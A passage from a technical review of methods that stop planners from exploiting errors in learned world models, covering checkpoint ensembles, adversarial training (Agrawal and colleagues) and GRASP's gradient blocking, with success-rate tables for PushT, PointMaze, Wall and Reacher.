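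Checkpoints from the same recipe shared 80% to 99% of this error. On Wall, their correlation was 0.91, so by the formula used earlier for judges, three checkpoints are equivalent to only about 1.06 independent ones. Using one checkpoint from each recipe lowers the correlation on Wall to 0.68 and raises the effective number to 1.27. Checkpoints from different recipes gave a larger gain than checkpoints from the same recipe on all six combinations of model and task, although none of the six differences was statistically significant by itself.

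These figures probably exaggerate how much error world models trained separately from the start would share, because all the checkpoints began as the same released model and received only 1,500 further updates. In an ensemble trained from different random weights, more of the error could be specific to each member, although every member would still learn any fault in the recordings.

Even a small individual share can matter when several candidates have almost the same cost. In one Cube problem, each of the three checkpoints alone selected a plan that failed, and two selected the same plan. The combined score selected a plan that left the cube 1.6 centimeters from its goal. When Lu and colleagues used the combined score in every iteration of CEM, with replanning, LeWM's success rate on PushT rose to 92.0%. A single fine-tuned checkpoint reached 89.6%, or 89.3% with three times as many candidates.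 Across nine comparisons specified in advance, the average improvement over single checkpoints was only 0.5 percentage points.

The disagreement penalty had mixed effects. On the saved candidates, the plain average beat a single checkpoint in 16 of 18 configurations, while the average with the penalty did so in 12. In the PushT test with replanning, the penalty raised success from 90.8% to 92.0%. This resembles the results for reward models, where cautious scoring also improved little on the mean.

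### Adversarial training of world models

Another approach changes the world model so that a search has fewer errors to exploit. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) adapted adversarial training to planners that use derivatives instead of sampling. Such a planner repeatedly changes the actions in the direction that most reduces the predicted distance to the goal. On PointMaze, the gap between the true and predicted distances for its plans grew as the search continued, while CEM had almost no gap.

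That result for CEM agrees with the adversarial rate of zero that Tian and colleagues found on PointMaze, but the 52% rate on Wall shows that the result does not hold for every task.

The training method takes a recorded latent state $z_t$, action $a_t$ and next state $z_{t+1}$, then looks for small changes to the state and action that make the prediction as wrong as possible:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta_z\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon_z,\ \lVert\delta_a\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon_a} \big\lVert f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\, a_t+\delta_a) - z_{t+1}\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

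The inner search is a single gradient step from a random starting point, which limits the compute needed for training. Agrawal and colleagues compared this with the more direct remedy of running the planner, executing its plans in the simulator, and training the model on the actual outcomes. The table gives DINO-WM's success rates with replanning on 50 problems per task.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Gradient planner, trained on its own executed plans | Gradient planner, adversarially trained model | CEM, original model |
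|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

With adversarial training, the gradient planner performed at least as well as CEM on all four tasks, in about a tenth of the planning time. The training also reduced the gap between predicted and true distance. The authors attribute this to a smoother relationship between actions and predicted cost, which leaves fewer false minima where the planner can get stuck.

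The failure of the more direct remedy on PushT and Wall is surprising, because the dynamics ensembles described earlier correct shared errors by learning from executed plans. But here the researchers fine-tuned the model for only one pass through the new trajectories, and the gradient planner may have found new errors as training removed old ones. The result is therefore weak evidence against repeated correction in general.

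Adversarial training changes the inputs but keeps the recorded next state as the correct answer, so it cannot correct faults in that answer, which limits its use on data like the Wall recordings. The success rates also include replanning, so they give little information about single searches. Making a predictor robust to small changes in its inputs does not make the whole model robust. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) misled a DINO-WM by altering the camera images that reached its encoder, even though its predictor had been adversarially trained.

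Agrawal and colleagues' method also improved LeWM, from 72% to 82% on PushT and from 74% to 80% on Wall. But they planned with only one world model at a time, so their results do not show whether adversarial training would make the errors of several world models more alike, as it may for image classifiers.

### Blocking the gradients that a planner can exploit

*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) changes the planner but not the world model. Its planner, GRASP, chooses the intermediate states of a plan as well as its actions. It starts with a rough guess for each state, then adjusts states and actions together until each state follows from the one before. This avoids computing derivatives through a long chain of predictions, but it also lets the optimizer exploit the model through the intermediate states.

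The researchers found that a tiny change to almost any state could make the world model predict that the goal would follow in one step, even with no action at all. This closely resembles the altered panda, with the latent state in place of the image. GRASP therefore ignores the derivative of each prediction with respect to the state it starts from. If $F$ is the world model, $z^*$ the goal, and $\bar s_t$ a copy of state $s_t$ that the optimizer treats as fixed, GRASP minimizes

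$$\sum_t \lVert F(\bar s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1}\rVert^2 \;+\; \gamma \sum_t \lVert F(\bar s_t, a_t) - z^*\rVert^2.$$

The first sum makes successive states consistent, and the second, with weight $\gamma$, pulls every prediction toward the goal. GRASP also adds random noise to the states to escape poor solutions and periodically takes ordinary gradient steps through the full sequence of predictions.

On PushT with a horizon of 40 steps, GRASP succeeded on 59.0% of problems when it blocked these derivatives and 46.6% when it did not. CEM did slightly better, with 61.4%, but fell behind on longer plans. At 60 steps, GRASP succeeded on 26.2% and CEM on 7.2%, and at 80 steps the rates were 10.4% and 2.8%.

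Psenka and colleagues describe these figures as "task success under the learned world model". If that means success was determined from the model's own predictions, an adversarial plan would count as a success, and the comparison would show only which planner better optimizes the prediction. Blocking the derivatives would also have no effect on CEM, which doesn't use derivatives and can change the predicted states only through the actions. GRASP also planned with a single world model, so the experiments do not show whether a change of state that causes a false prediction in one model would also cause one in a separately trained model.
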